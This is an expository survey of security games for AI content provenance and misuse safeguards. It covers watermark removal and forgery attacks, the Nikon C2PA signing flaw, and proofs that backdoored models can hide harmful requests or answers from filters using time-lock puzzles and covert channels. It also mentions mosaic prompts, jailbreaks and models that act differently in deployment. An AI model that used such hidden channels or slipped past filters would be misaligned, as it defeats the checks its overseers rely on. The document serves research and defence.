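The definition of an ideal code limits how many bits an attacker may flip, but some bits take a smaller change to flip than others. In the pseudorandom-code watermark for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the codeword sets only the signs of the 16,384 normally distributed numbers in the starting vector. Changing 0.01 to −0.01 moves the vector much less than changing 2 to −2. An attacker who recovers the vector from the image can flip the signs of the numbers closest to zero.

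In *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared this targeted attack with white noise, which changes every number at random. They measured distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At a distortion of 2, the targeted attack flipped 4.9% of the signs and white noise flipped 0.5%.

Under the normal distribution, the targeted attacker can flip a quarter of the signs with a distortion of about 23. White noise would need a distortion of about 128, the typical length of the whole starting vector. A watermark can therefore be undetectable and use an ideal code but be much easier to remove than its resistance to random noise suggests.

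### The IND and REM games

Lee and Chang define four games for watermarks placed in the starting vector. In the two removal games, the attacker may distort the target by at most ε. White noise is the baseline because enough of it removes any such mark.

| Game | What the attacker receives | The scheme is secure if |
|---|---|---|
| IND0 | One vector, marked or unmarked | No efficient attacker can tell which it is noticeably better than by guessing |
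| IND1 | Many marked and unmarked vectors, then one to classify | No efficient attacker can classify it noticeably better than by guessing |
| REM1 | Many marked and unmarked vectors, then a marked target | No efficient attacker removes the mark noticeably more often than white noise of size c × ε |
| REM2 | The same as in REM1, plus the detector's answers to one batch of queries, sent before the target arrives | No efficient attacker removes the mark noticeably more often than white noise of size c × ε |

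If c is 1, an attacker can do no better than adding noise. The guarantee is relative, so a watermark that disappears under slight noise could still satisfy it.

Lee and Chang compare the step to REM2 with the step from IND-CPA to IND-CCA1. REM2 is narrower in one respect, because its attacker must choose the whole batch of queries in advance, while an IND-CCA1 attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous answer. They argue that a batch is realistic because attackers can spread it over many accounts to get around per-account limits.

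### Hiding the detector's boundary

Lee and colleagues had already proposed a defence against the targeted attack. The provider applies a secret rotation to the starting vector before generating the image, and the detector reverses it before reading the signs. Rotation preserves lengths and leaves the distribution of normally distributed vectors unchanged, so attackers can learn nothing about the secret rotation from marked samples. They no longer know which directions flip signs, and any change they make affects the signs like noise in a random direction.

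They proved that this boundary hiding achieves REM1 security with c = 1. The proof requires an undetectable watermark and a "well-behaved" detector, which accepts everything close enough to a codeword. A detector with an exception to this rule could undo the protection. For example, it might reject any vector shifted in the direction of the sum of two codewords, and an attacker could produce that shift by adding two marked samples.

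Lee and colleagues suspected that the detector's answers would eventually reveal the rotation, and Lee and Chang confirmed it. If an attacker makes many copies of a marked vector and adds random noise to each, the copies that escape detection tend to have moved furthest along the hidden directions that flip signs. Statistical analysis of enough such copies can recover those directions. The provider uses the same rotation for every image, so an attacker who recovers it once can easily run the targeted attack on all later images.

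For vectors the size of Stable Diffusion 2.1's, the experiment used about 268 million queries and took 23 hours on five graphics processors. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity between 0.87 and 0.99 with the true ones, depending on how many flips the detector tolerated. A perfect match scores 1 and a random guess about 0.008.

The experiment presumably gave vectors directly to the detector, because it handled more than 3,000 queries a second and generating one image takes 2.5 seconds. Attackers using a public service would have to submit images. If each account allowed 1,000 queries a day, the attack would take about nine months with a thousand accounts. The attack disproves the security claim for REM2, but it would be hard to carry out against a well-run service.

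### A new rotation for every image

Lee and Chang's repair adds a one-time rotation to the long-term one. To mark an image, the provider does the following:

1. Draw a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. Encode the nonce with a pseudorandom code and store it in the signs of the first half of the vector.
3. Set the signs of the second half to a pattern computed from the nonce with a secret key, then apply a one-time rotation generated from the nonce to this half.
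4. Apply the long-term secret rotation to the whole vector.

The detector reverses the long-term rotation and reads the nonce from the first half. It then reverses the one-time rotation and compares the second half with the expected pattern. In hybrid encryption, a long-term key similarly protects a one-time key, which protects the message.

The detector reports a mark only if both halves pass. A failure in the first half could reveal something about the long-term rotation, so the design makes that half more tolerant. In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the first half still passed with 31% of its signs flipped, while the second half, carrying a 512-bit message, passed with up to 26% flipped. The theorem requires a gap of about 3.7 percentage points between the two tolerances at this size. An attacker who does not know the rotations flips roughly the same share of signs in both halves, so the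 second half fails first. The detector's answers then reveal almost nothing except details of a rotation that the provider will not use again.

The theorem states that no efficient REM2 attacker with a distortion budget of ε does noticeably better than white noise of size √2 × ε. It assumes that the pseudorandom code, the keyed function and the rotation generator are all secure.

The factor of √2 comes from the split into halves. The proof allows for an attacker who has learned which directions belong to each half, but not which directions flip signs. With a budget of 10, this attacker can put all 10 into the second half. White noise spreads over both halves, so it needs a total of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, to put 10 into each. Lee and Chang show that the factor cannot be reduced for this attacker.

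### Tests on Stable Diffusion

The query attack that had recovered the old defence's rotation failed against the new scheme, with an average similarity of at most 0.01. Lee and Chang also tried the targeted sign-flipping attack on 100 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The attack and white noise each removed 1% of the marks at a distortion of 10 and 8% at 30. With a 512-bit message, the targeted attack removed 19% at 30 and white noise removed 17%, a difference of two images. The sign-flipping attack did not use the detector's answers, so these removal rates are stronger evidence about REM1 than about REM2.

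After JPEG compression at 50% quality, the detector found 93% of the marks in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 94% in images from the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The mark also survived an attack that adds noise to the image and regenerates it with a diffusion model.

The watermark hardly changed image quality. On FID, a measure of the statistical distance between two collections of images where lower is better, 10,000 watermarked images scored 63.8, compared with 63.5 for unmarked ones. The standard deviation was about 0.3 for both. However, the rotations require a lot of memory and time for large models. Stable Diffusion XL needed about 20 gigabytes of memory for them, and marking an image added 1.2 seconds to the 7.3 seconds it took to generate.

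### Distortion in the vector and in the picture

The theorem's budget applies to the starting vector, which lies in latent space, and is only a rough guide to how much the picture changes. Lee and colleagues measured visible change with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. They ran the targeted attack on the undefended watermark, estimating the starting vector from the image without knowing the prompt. The average SSIM was 0.96 at a distortion of 4, 0.92 at 8 and 0.83 at 12.

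Larger distortions therefore changed the picture more, but the kind of distortion also mattered. White noise of size 12 reduced SSIM to 0.73, while another attack ruined the example picture at size 8. That attack moved the chosen numbers just past zero, which flips the most signs for a given distortion. The generator is designed for normally distributed numbers, and this attack leaves too many of them close to zero.

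A small visible change can also correspond to a large distortion. The slight crop that Francati and colleagues tested flipped about half of the signs, as many as an unrelated starting vector would, and such a vector would typically lie at a distance of about 181. The cropped picture may therefore be far outside the budgets in these tests, and a proof that a watermark survives a distortion of 30 would not cover it.

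Having to estimate the starting vector from the image also complicates the threat model. At a distortion of 8, attackers who knew the exact vector removed 12% of the marks, while those who had to estimate it removed 31%. The detector makes a similar estimate, so the attackers' errors helped them target the signs it would read. Lee and Chang's theorem treats estimation errors as random noise and does not cover attackers who deliberately exploit them.

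### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Lee and Chang do not claim security in REM3, their name for the game with adaptive queries. They outline a likely attack in which the attacker first learns one image's one-time rotation from a large set of queries, then sends further queries that leave the second half of the vector unchanged. The new answers depend only on the first half, so they gradually reveal the long-term rotation. A secure scheme would probably have to do without that rotation, but then the detector would need another way to find the one-time rotation.

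In the meantime, Lee and Chang suggest that providers limit queries, delay answers and watch for suspicious sequences. They argue that adaptive attacks are slow because each query has to wait for an earlier answer. But the attack they outline seems to need only two large batches of queries, and the attacker could spread each batch over many accounts. If so, the guarantee could fail as soon as the attacker sends the second batch.

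REM2 also forbids queries about the target. An attacker who has the target image and can make such queries could keep trying different noise until the mark disappeared, like the rewriting program with a detector. White noise of size 30 removes the mark in 8% of attempts, so at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. The figure for a typical image may be lower, because some images are probably more fragile than others.

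An ideal pseudorandom code protects against an attacker who queries the detector repeatedly, as long as the attack and the detector's estimation errors together flip less than the permitted share of signs, which must be below a quarter. However, the attacker can choose the signs that are easiest to flip. Lee and Chang's scheme prevents that choice but allows only one batch of queries. Neither paper proves a guarantee against both repeated queries and targeted flips.

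### Tracing many users with one set of keys

Attackers and investigators can both combine material from many outputs that share a key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* considers a romance scam run through a chatbot account. Tracing the messages to an account might stop the scammer from moving to another platform, while detecting that they are machine-written does not.

Giving each user a separate key works badly at scale. With 180 million users, the provider would have to test each text against 180 million keys. Even if each key had a false-positive rate of one in a million, a text without a watermark would match about 180 keys on average.

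The paper's method gives each user a number instead. Twenty-eight bits are enough for 180 million users. The provider draws two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, which makes 56 keys. The model generates text in blocks, each with enough entropy to carry a mark. For each block, it picks a random bit of the user's number and marks the block with the key for that bit's value. To trace a text, the provider tests it with all 56 keys and reads off the bits.

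Because the model picks the bits at random, it may repeat some many times before it reaches others. Recovering all the bits of an L-bit number takes at most L × (ln L + λ) surviving blocks, except with probability e^(−λ). For 28 bits and a failure rate of one in a thousand, that is about 287 blocks. If each block needed 128 bits of entropy and each word supplied one, the text would have to be about 37,000 words long. Tracing is therefore practical for a bot that has sent thousands of messages, but not for a single essay.

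The blocks can come from different responses and appear in any order. The number required does not grow with the amount of marked text the attacker has seen. One surviving block is still enough to show that the text is marked.

Users who combine their outputs could mix the bits of their numbers and implicate someone innocent. To prevent this, the provider replaces the numbers with codewords from a fingerprinting code. Film distributors can use such codes to mark review copies, so that a pirated film spliced from several copies can still be traced to at least one of the reviewers responsible. As long as the group of users is no larger than a chosen limit c, the code identifies at least one of them and accuses no one else, except with negligible probability.

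The number of blocks needed is proportional to c² × log²c, where c is the maximum number of colluders, so raising c from two to four multiplies it by 16. The provider must also compare the text with every user's codeword, although checking only for a watermark remains fast.

In these proofs, attackers can query the model adaptively but not the detector or the tracing service. A provider that opened tracing to the public would need a new proof, because attackers could learn from each answer which user their altered text now traced to.

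## Guarantees against forged provenance

A forger tries to pass off content as the work of a provider that didn't make it. The forger may want to blame a company for text its model didn't write, or to present a generated picture as a photograph. Cryptographers have long had a precise definition of forgery for digital signatures, and both signed metadata and some watermarks rely on it.

### The signature game

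Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, use the standard game:

1. The challenger generates a private signing key and a public verification key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker requests signatures on any messages they like.
3. The attacker submits a message and a signature.
4. The attacker wins if the signature is valid and the message is not one of those requested in step 2.

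A signature scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of winning.

A small example shows why step 2 matters. In the simplest form of RSA signatures, with modulus 33 and private exponent 7, the signature on a message m is m⁷ modulo 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which should give m modulo 33. The signature on 2 is 29, and on 3 it is 9. An attacker who requests both can multiply them to get 261, which is 30 modulo 33. The cube of 30 is 6 modulo 33, so the attacker has a valid signature on 6 without requesting it. Practical schemes hash the message before signing, so multiplying the signatures on two messages generally doesn't give a valid signature on their product.

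A message that the signer signed at the attacker's request never counts as a forgery, whatever it says. If a signer will sign anything, an attacker can therefore get a valid signature on a false message without winning the security game.

### What a signed C2PA record proves

A C2PA record can state who made a file, when, and how it was edited. A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular private key signed this record for this file and that neither has changed since, but it doesn't show that the record is true.

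The guarantee does not cover removing the record, because an attacker wins the signature game only by forging a valid signature. It also does not cover replacing the record with one signed with the attacker's own key.

The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, the same kind used for secure websites and signed PDFs. A certificate authority vouches for the holder of a key, a higher authority vouches for the first authority, and the verifier checks that this chain leads to an authority it trusts. C2PA has published its own list of trusted authorities since January 2024.

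A claim such as "this is a photograph taken with this camera" therefore depends on three further conditions:

- Key custody. Anyone who copies the private key can make signatures that no verifier can tell from genuine ones.
- Certificate issue. The authorities must not give certificates to impostors or to devices that fail to meet the requirements.
- Honest capture. The camera must sign only what its own sensor recorded. An attacker who can feed it other image data has a signing oracle.

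The security document that C2PA publishes covers threats and countermeasures, but it does not estimate how likely any threat is.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

The third condition failed at Nikon in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon (2025) announced an update for its Z6 III camera with an "Authenticity Service" intended to make images more credible. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode that let it sign a picture from a second, uncertified camera. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, and C2PA's online verifier accepted the signature.

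In the game's terms, Horshack made a signing request that the camera should have refused. He did not steal a key or break the signature scheme.

Nikon suspended the service and then emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. The email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, warns that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The warning also applied to honest photographers' pictures, because the same certificates covered real and fake pictures.

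Revocation works only if verifiers check for it. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available validation tools did not do so by default, so they kept accepting Horshack's images. The images failed validation once he turned the check on. Cameras with a certificate could also keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The Authenticity Service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

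Other manufacturers have added checks on the scene being photographed. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen. This helps detect photographs of fake images, but Horshack's attack didn't involve photographing the pug. To prevent that kind of attack, a camera must also not sign image data that it didn't capture.

### Text watermarks that anyone can check

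A signature can also be embedded in the text itself, where deleting the metadata won't remove it. Fairoze and colleagues wanted a watermark that people could check without asking the provider. Someone with a medical summary may not want to send it to the provider, and a court can't rely on the provider's detector if the provider is accused of producing the text. Publishing an ordinary watermark key would solve both problems, but it would also let anyone watermark any text.

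Their scheme works as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening passage as usual.
2. The provider signs a hash of the passage, adds some error correction, and masks the result so that it looks random.
3. The model writes the next block of text repeatedly until a public hash of the block equals the first bit of the masked signature. It does the same for each remaining bit.
4. To check a text, anyone can recompute the hashes, recover the signature and verify it with the public key.

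Each bit takes two attempts on average. The error correction is for places where the model has no choice of words.

In the most compact version, the opening passage and each block were 16 characters long, and the signature was 328 bits. At one bit per block, the signature took 5,248 characters, or more than 1,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's quality ratings did not clearly differ between the marked text and ordinary output.

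The mark is fragile because each block's hash depends on the blocks before it. If an attacker changes one character, about half of the later bits will be wrong, and the version with error correction could repair only two. The proof of robustness requires an unaltered stretch of about 10,500 characters, twice the length of a passage with its signature. An attacker with the public key can test edits privately, so the provider can't limit the number of queries.

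The theorem guarantees only that a flagged text shares at least one passage with genuine output, and that passage may be as short as the opening. With these settings, the opening is 16 characters, the length of "according to the". The signature covers the opening but not the text that hides the signature, so the theorem does not rule out a forgery that combines a genuine opening with different text carrying the same signature. A longer opening would strengthen the guarantee, but in this design it would also require longer blocks and a longer text.

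*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a public watermark that survives more editing by keeping the signature out of the text. The provider signs a short record and publishes it in a registry. Each token counts as a vote for or against one bit derived from the record, and the verifier checks whether the votes agree with any signed record. In tests with 30 prompts, the detector accepted at least 29 of the 30 texts under each of eight kinds of editing and reuse. It accepted no unmarked texts and no texts checked in the wrong context, but 30 texts per test are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

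The scheme's signature protects the registry. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can compute the votes, an attacker can write new text that agrees with an existing record. In that case, the scheme guarantees only that attackers cannot produce evidence for a record the provider never signed, apart from chance matches.

### One changed word

A robust watermark is easy to forge, even without the key. The attacker takes a genuine marked response and changes a decisive word, as in the earlier example of the minister and the bribe. A detector that tolerates a few changed words will still flag the result.

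In the earlier green-list example, a 200-token text with 140 green tokens scored 5.7. Replacing one token can turn red at most two tokens, the replaced one and the next, so the score falls no lower than about 5.4, well above the threshold of 4.

*No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) describes a test of this attack, called piggyback spoofing. The attacker had watermarked responses and a second language model, but neither the key nor the detector. The second model changed fewer than three words in a sentence to make it false or reverse its meaning. The detector still flagged 94% of the altered texts as watermarked. The researchers read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent and had wrong or opposite content. In one, the early computer ENIAC was 1,000 times slower than its rivals instead of 1,000 times faster. That change and two false dates lowered the detection score only from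 4.93 to 4.36.

No choice of key can prevent this. Pang recommends against using a robust watermark alone as proof of authenticity, and suggests adding a fragile, signature-based one. Zhao and colleagues proposed a similar separation between checks for detection and attribution. If the robust check passes and the fragile one fails, the text probably came from the model and someone has changed it since. A company accused over the ENIAC text could then show that the exact wording was not its own, if the original was long enough to carry a signature.

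### Learning to imitate a watermark

Other forgers write their own text and try to make it pass as watermarked. *MarkSec* says this kind of spoofing usually follows "stealing", in which the attacker learns the watermark's pattern from examples. *TANGO* (2026) notes that an attacker can also train a small model on watermarked text until it reproduces the watermark, without working out the key.

How often forgery succeeds depends on the attacker's access and the watermark's design. Pang and colleagues gave an attacker 2.2 million tokens of text from a model with a green-list watermark. Forgeries succeeded 91% of the time when the provider used one key, 13% with three keys, and almost never with more than seven. But using many keys made the watermark easier to remove. An attacker who repeated each prompt could average out the different biases the keys introduced, and with more than seven keys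 this removed the watermark over 97% of the time.

Access to a detector also helps forgers, because they can see which words raise the score. Pang and colleagues added random noise to the score, which reduced this attack's success rate to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise was less effective against watermark removal.

Attackers may need much less data than 2.2 million tokens. In *RLSpoofer* (2026), the attacker knew nothing about the watermark's design and had no detector. After training on 100 pairs of texts, a 4-billion-parameter model forged one watermark 62% of the time. A baseline method with 10,000 examples succeeded 6% of the time. So a provider can't assume that limiting the number of watermarked samples will prevent forgery.

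Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, tested an attacker who uses knowledge of a watermark's design to choose between forging and removing it. The attacker has watermarked text, ordinary text and a language model, but no key or detector. Google's SynthID-Text derives its key from the last few tokens, so the tokens it favors change constantly and are hard to learn. On a small open model, the attacker forged this watermark 6% of the time, but paraphrasing erased 66% of its signal. Watermarks that survived paraphrasing had more stable keys, and the attacker forged them most of the time.

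Carmona and colleagues propose a compromise called KeyedLex, which chooses each sentence's green list based on the grammar of the previous sentence. Paraphrasing usually changes words more than grammar, and the detector tries every list in case the grammar has changed. The paper scores each watermark by its loss under whichever attack works better against it. That loss is about half for KeyedLex and two thirds for the best alternative.

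The 6% figure for SynthID-Text covers attackers who write their own text, but not those who change a single word in a genuine response, which is easier and needs no learning. These results also come from tests of particular attacks, so a better attack could raise the figures.

### Signatures that tolerate small changes

A watermark can be both undetectable and robust and still allow forgery, even of completely new text. Suppose a model writes random bits, and its provider marks them with Christ and Gunn's basic pseudorandom code, so that each response is a codeword. An attacker can forge a marked response by collecting three real ones and adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The forgery differs from each of the three in about half of its positions.

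Each codeword is the sum of some secret generators, a fixed pad and noise. Adding three codewords modulo 2 gives another codeword with more noise, because three copies of the pad sum to one. If the provider adds noise by flipping 5% of the bits in each codeword, about 14% are flipped in the sum. The sum passes a three-bit parity check 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unmarked string, so a detector with enough checks will flag it as watermarked.

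An ideal pseudorandom code blocks this attack because its decoder rejects anything far from the codewords the provider issued. Lin and colleagues explain that this isn't enough for ordinary text, because predictable words force a response to differ from its codeword. A text can therefore be far from every genuine response and still be close to a codeword.

Their own scheme uses robust signatures, which remain valid if the signed message changes slightly. The provider divides the text into blocks and computes a short digest of each one, using a hash that lets anyone tell from two digests whether the original blocks differ in more than the permitted share of positions. The provider signs each digest and hides the digest and signature in the next block. The detector recovers the signed digest and compares it with the preceding block.

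A forger would have to either make a valid signature on a new digest, which would break the ordinary signature scheme, or reuse an old signed digest with a very different block, which would break the hash. Lin and colleagues prove that neither is feasible under standard assumptions, even if the attacker has the verification key.

The digest also shows which bits have changed, and this makes recoverability possible. If someone replaced "faster" with "slower" in the ENIAC text, the detector would still find the mark and could restore the original word.

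The guarantee has three main limits:

- It covers substitutions only. Deleting the word "not" shifts the rest of its block, so the proof no longer promises that the detector will recover the original. Lin and colleagues expect that a version for insertions and deletions is possible.
- The last block of a flagged passage may be the attacker's own, because no later block contains its digest. All the others must be close to consecutive blocks of one genuine response.
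- The version with a public key tolerates a smaller share of changes than the version with a secret key.

Images need a different measure of closeness, since a small crop can change every pixel value. One approach is to sign a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image, assuming that only similar-looking images give similar lists. Lin and colleagues report that earlier researchers easily found images that looked different but gave similar lists on several such networks. A forger could use such a pair to transfer a valid mark to an unrelated image. The dissertation *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI* concludes that a public and robust image watermark is possible in theory, but that current machine learning cannot produce the network it needs.

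### Detection keys limited to a topic

*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) proposes detection keys that work only on certain content, which gives providers an option between publishing their detection key and keeping it entirely secret. For example, a conference could give each area chair a key for papers in that chair's field. A leaked key would then reveal nothing useful about watermarks in other fields.

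The provider uses a classifier to identify the topic of each response and derives a separate watermark key for that topic from one master secret. A detection key lets its holder derive only the watermark keys for permitted topics.

Their soundness game gives the attacker one of these limited keys. The attacker wins if the provider's master detector flags content that the attacker produced on a topic outside the key's scope. Unlike the attacker in Lin and colleagues' game, this one cannot request marked responses. With such access, it could win by copying a response on a topic outside the key's scope. The theorem shows that a limited key does not help its holder forge marks on other topics, but it does not cover forgers who collect marked text. It also assumes that small edits cannot change which topic the classifier assigns.

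In a prototype with five topics, the correct key detected 86% to 98% of single-topic responses. Keys for other topics also flagged 14% to 33% of these responses, mainly because the underlying code had a high false-positive rate at the lengths tested. With so many false positives, a positive result would be poor grounds for accusing an author, even if nobody had tried to forge the watermark.

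## Proofs about safeguards against misuse

The watermark games end with a detector's verdict, but there is no agreed test for whether a safeguard has let a harmful answer through. The same answer can even protect one person and hurt another. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they instead claimed to suspect a coworker of planning this and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics with examples, which a bully could get by making the same claim.

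Attackers can also split a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones and combine the harmless answers into a harmful one. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes these "mosaic prompts", which Glukhov and colleagues proposed in 2024. If a game tests each answer separately, the attacker loses every round but still gets the harmful answer.

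### A security game for answers

Villa and colleagues write the yes-or-no test in their game as a predicate, φ. It takes a prompt, a context and an answer, and is true if the answer is correct, useful and harmless. The context is everything else the system gives the model, such as the developer's instructions or a web page. The definition includes usefulness because an answer can be correct and harmless but no help. For example, a system asked about the user's next meeting might reply that it is the one after the current meeting. If the context includes the whole conversation, φ could in principle recognise a mosaic attack within that conversation, but not one spread over several accounts.

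The completeness game has no attacker. The challenger trains the system on untampered data, then an efficient algorithm chooses a prompt and context without access to the trained model. The system is p-complete if its answer satisfies φ with probability at least p for every such algorithm. In the security game, an attacker chooses the prompt, and flags determine whether they can also inspect the trained model, change the training data or control the context, for example by planting text on a web page that the model will read. A "black box" flag lets them query the model before choosing the final prompt.

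The attacker wins if the answer violates φ. Another rule excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to output that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus the failure rate that completeness already allows, which is 1 − p. If a system is 95% complete and an attacker makes it fail 30% of the time, the advantage is 25 percentage points.

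Under this baseline, an attacker can get past the safeguard most of the time and still have no advantage. Completeness covers every efficient way of choosing a prompt, including an algorithm that always outputs the same well-known jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals). If that jailbreak works 90% of the time, the system is at most 10% complete, and an attacker who uses it has no advantage. A small advantage is therefore reassuring only if p is high.

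### What a useful classifier has to reveal

Villa and colleagues also prove that usefulness conflicts with a strict form of privacy. In their privacy game, the attacker chooses all the training examples except one and proposes two candidates for the last one. The challenger picks one candidate at random, trains the model with it and gives the attacker the trained model. The attacker then has to guess which candidate the challenger used.

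Suppose an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs using n labelled pictures. If someone swapped every label, it would learn to call cats dogs just as accurately, provided it treats the two labels alike. Swapping the labels one at a time turns the first classifier into the second in n steps. The two classifiers disagree about most new pictures, so at least one swap must change the model's behaviour enough for an attacker to notice. If no attacker has an advantage above ε in detecting a single swap, the accuracy is at most ½ + nε.

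If ε is negligible, the classifier is hardly better than a coin toss. But ε doesn't have to be large for the classifier to be useful. With 10,000 pictures, the bound allows 90% accuracy once ε reaches 0.00004, which means an attacker guesses right 50.004% of the time. The theorem shows that a useful classifier can't meet the standard that cryptographers set for encryption, but it doesn't rule out a useful classifier that reveals very little about any one example.

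Villa and colleagues suggest protecting only the confidential data. A developer could remove this data before training, treat it differently during training, or count its disclosure as a violation of φ. Each option requires identifying the confidential data, which is another classification problem.

### Combining a generator with a filter

A designer can split φ into two tests, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One model, the generator, proposes answers that pass the first test, and another, the filter, accepts or rejects each answer according to the second. Villa and colleagues prove that the combination's failure rate is at most the sum of the two models' failure rates. If the generator is 99% complete and the filter is 98% complete, the combination is at least 97% complete. If no attacker with the given flags can make the generator fail more than 2% of the time or the filter more than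 3%, none can make the combination fail more than 5% of the time.

The sum holds only if a correct refusal counts as a good answer. Otherwise, if the generator produced a helpful but harmful answer and the filter correctly rejected it, the combination would fail even though both parts had worked.

The result lets designers analyse each part separately, as cryptographers do, but it assumes that they already have a filter that resists the attacker.

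### Prompt filters that run faster than the model

A prompt filter reads each request and decides whether to pass it to the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can block an attacker's prompts without also blocking innocent ones. Their main theorem says that for any model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an altered version of the model and a way of generating adversarial prompts that make the altered model carry out harmful requests. No filter that runs much faster than the altered model can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones.

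The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One version asks the solver to square a number t times modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Starting from 2, with n = 33 and t = 5, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Whoever chose the primes, 3 and 11, can take a shortcut. Squaring five times raises 2 to the power 32, and 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Raising 2 to the power 12 gives the same answer, 4. With primes hundreds of digits long, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications even if t is a trillion, while everyone else needs all t squarings.

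In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks random, and uses the puzzle in place of the random choices that would normally produce an innocent prompt. The altered model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and answers the request, but the filter doesn't have enough time to solve it.

An undetectable watermark also hides a signal in choices that look random, and Ball and colleagues say that watermarking research inspired their method.

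The theorem applies only if the filter is much faster than the model. If solving the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε below 1. If ε were ½, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps to solve would defeat filters limited to well under a million steps. The theorem would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. Ball and colleagues point out that filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, and that Llama Guard 4, a large filter, has about 12 billion parameters. The difference in size may not be enough by itself, but the gap in computation could be wider if the model reasons at length before answering and the filter reads each prompt only once.

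The formal theorem also limits the hidden message to about as many bits as the logarithm of the security parameter, which is enough to pick a request from a list that the altered model already holds. The filter's remaining advantage shrinks only polynomially as the security parameter grows, so it isn't negligible in the usual cryptographic sense.

### Output filters and filters that edit prompts

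Ball and colleagues prove related theorems for other filters and for models that cooperate with the attacker. In each case, they prove that at least one bad model exists. One assumption in the table is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| What the filter does | Filters that fail | Assumption | What the altered model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Solves puzzles hidden in prompts |
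| Rejects prompts | All efficient filters | One-way functions | Shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Rejects prompts | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption | Publishes a public key and keeps the private one |
| Rejects answers | All efficient filters, even those slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Hides harmful content in innocent-looking answers |
| Edits prompts | All efficient filters that make only permitted edits | A watermark that survives those edits | Shares a secret key with the attacker |

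The theorem on output filters uses an unusual definition of harm. It shows that for any model with varied enough output, there exist an altered model and a measure of harm such that the altered model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original's. The measure can use far more computing power than the filter, so it can solve a puzzle hidden in an answer. Ball and colleagues compare the measure to the outside world, where it eventually becomes clear whether a piece of advice was harmful. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

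Villa and colleagues object that the altered model and the measure of harm communicate through a covert channel, which contradicts their own notion of completeness. Villa and colleagues fix φ before anyone builds the model, while Ball and colleagues choose the model and the measure of harm together. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient output filter works for every model and every kind of harm. It doesn't show that filters fail on harm that is easy to recognise, and Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build in that case. It does describe a real danger if a malicious model is trying to pass secrets to a reader who will use more computing power on the answer than the filter can.

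A filter that edits prompts faces the same problem as someone trying to remove a watermark. The attacker marks the prompt using a key shared with the model, and the model misbehaves whenever it detects the mark. If the watermark survives every edit the filter may make, the filter must either reject the prompt or let the hidden signal through. Better watermarks therefore make this attack stronger. The theorem does not cover filters that rewrite prompts freely, and Zhang and colleagues' random-walk theorem suggests that such a filter could remove the mark.

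### Are the altered models too contrived to matter?

No developer would knowingly train a model to look for puzzles in the word choices of its prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that their models' behavior is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before. Programmers had regarded a flaw in smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical edge case until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Ball and colleagues also cite evidence that some language models behave differently in training and in deployment. In the conference version of the paper, they add that existing models will decode disguised requests that small filters miss.

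They also argue that an external filter has to work for any model behind it. This argument is convincing for a regulator, or for a company filtering a model it can't inspect. The altered model almost always behaves exactly like the original on innocent prompts, so ordinary testing probably wouldn't reveal which one the company had.

The argument is weaker for a developer who trained both the model and the filter. An ordinary model won't decode a hidden puzzle without being told how. If the attacker explains the method in the prompt, the prompt no longer looks innocent, and the filter can reject it. The evidence about training and deployment shows that models can behave unexpectedly, but not that they can decode such a puzzle without instructions.

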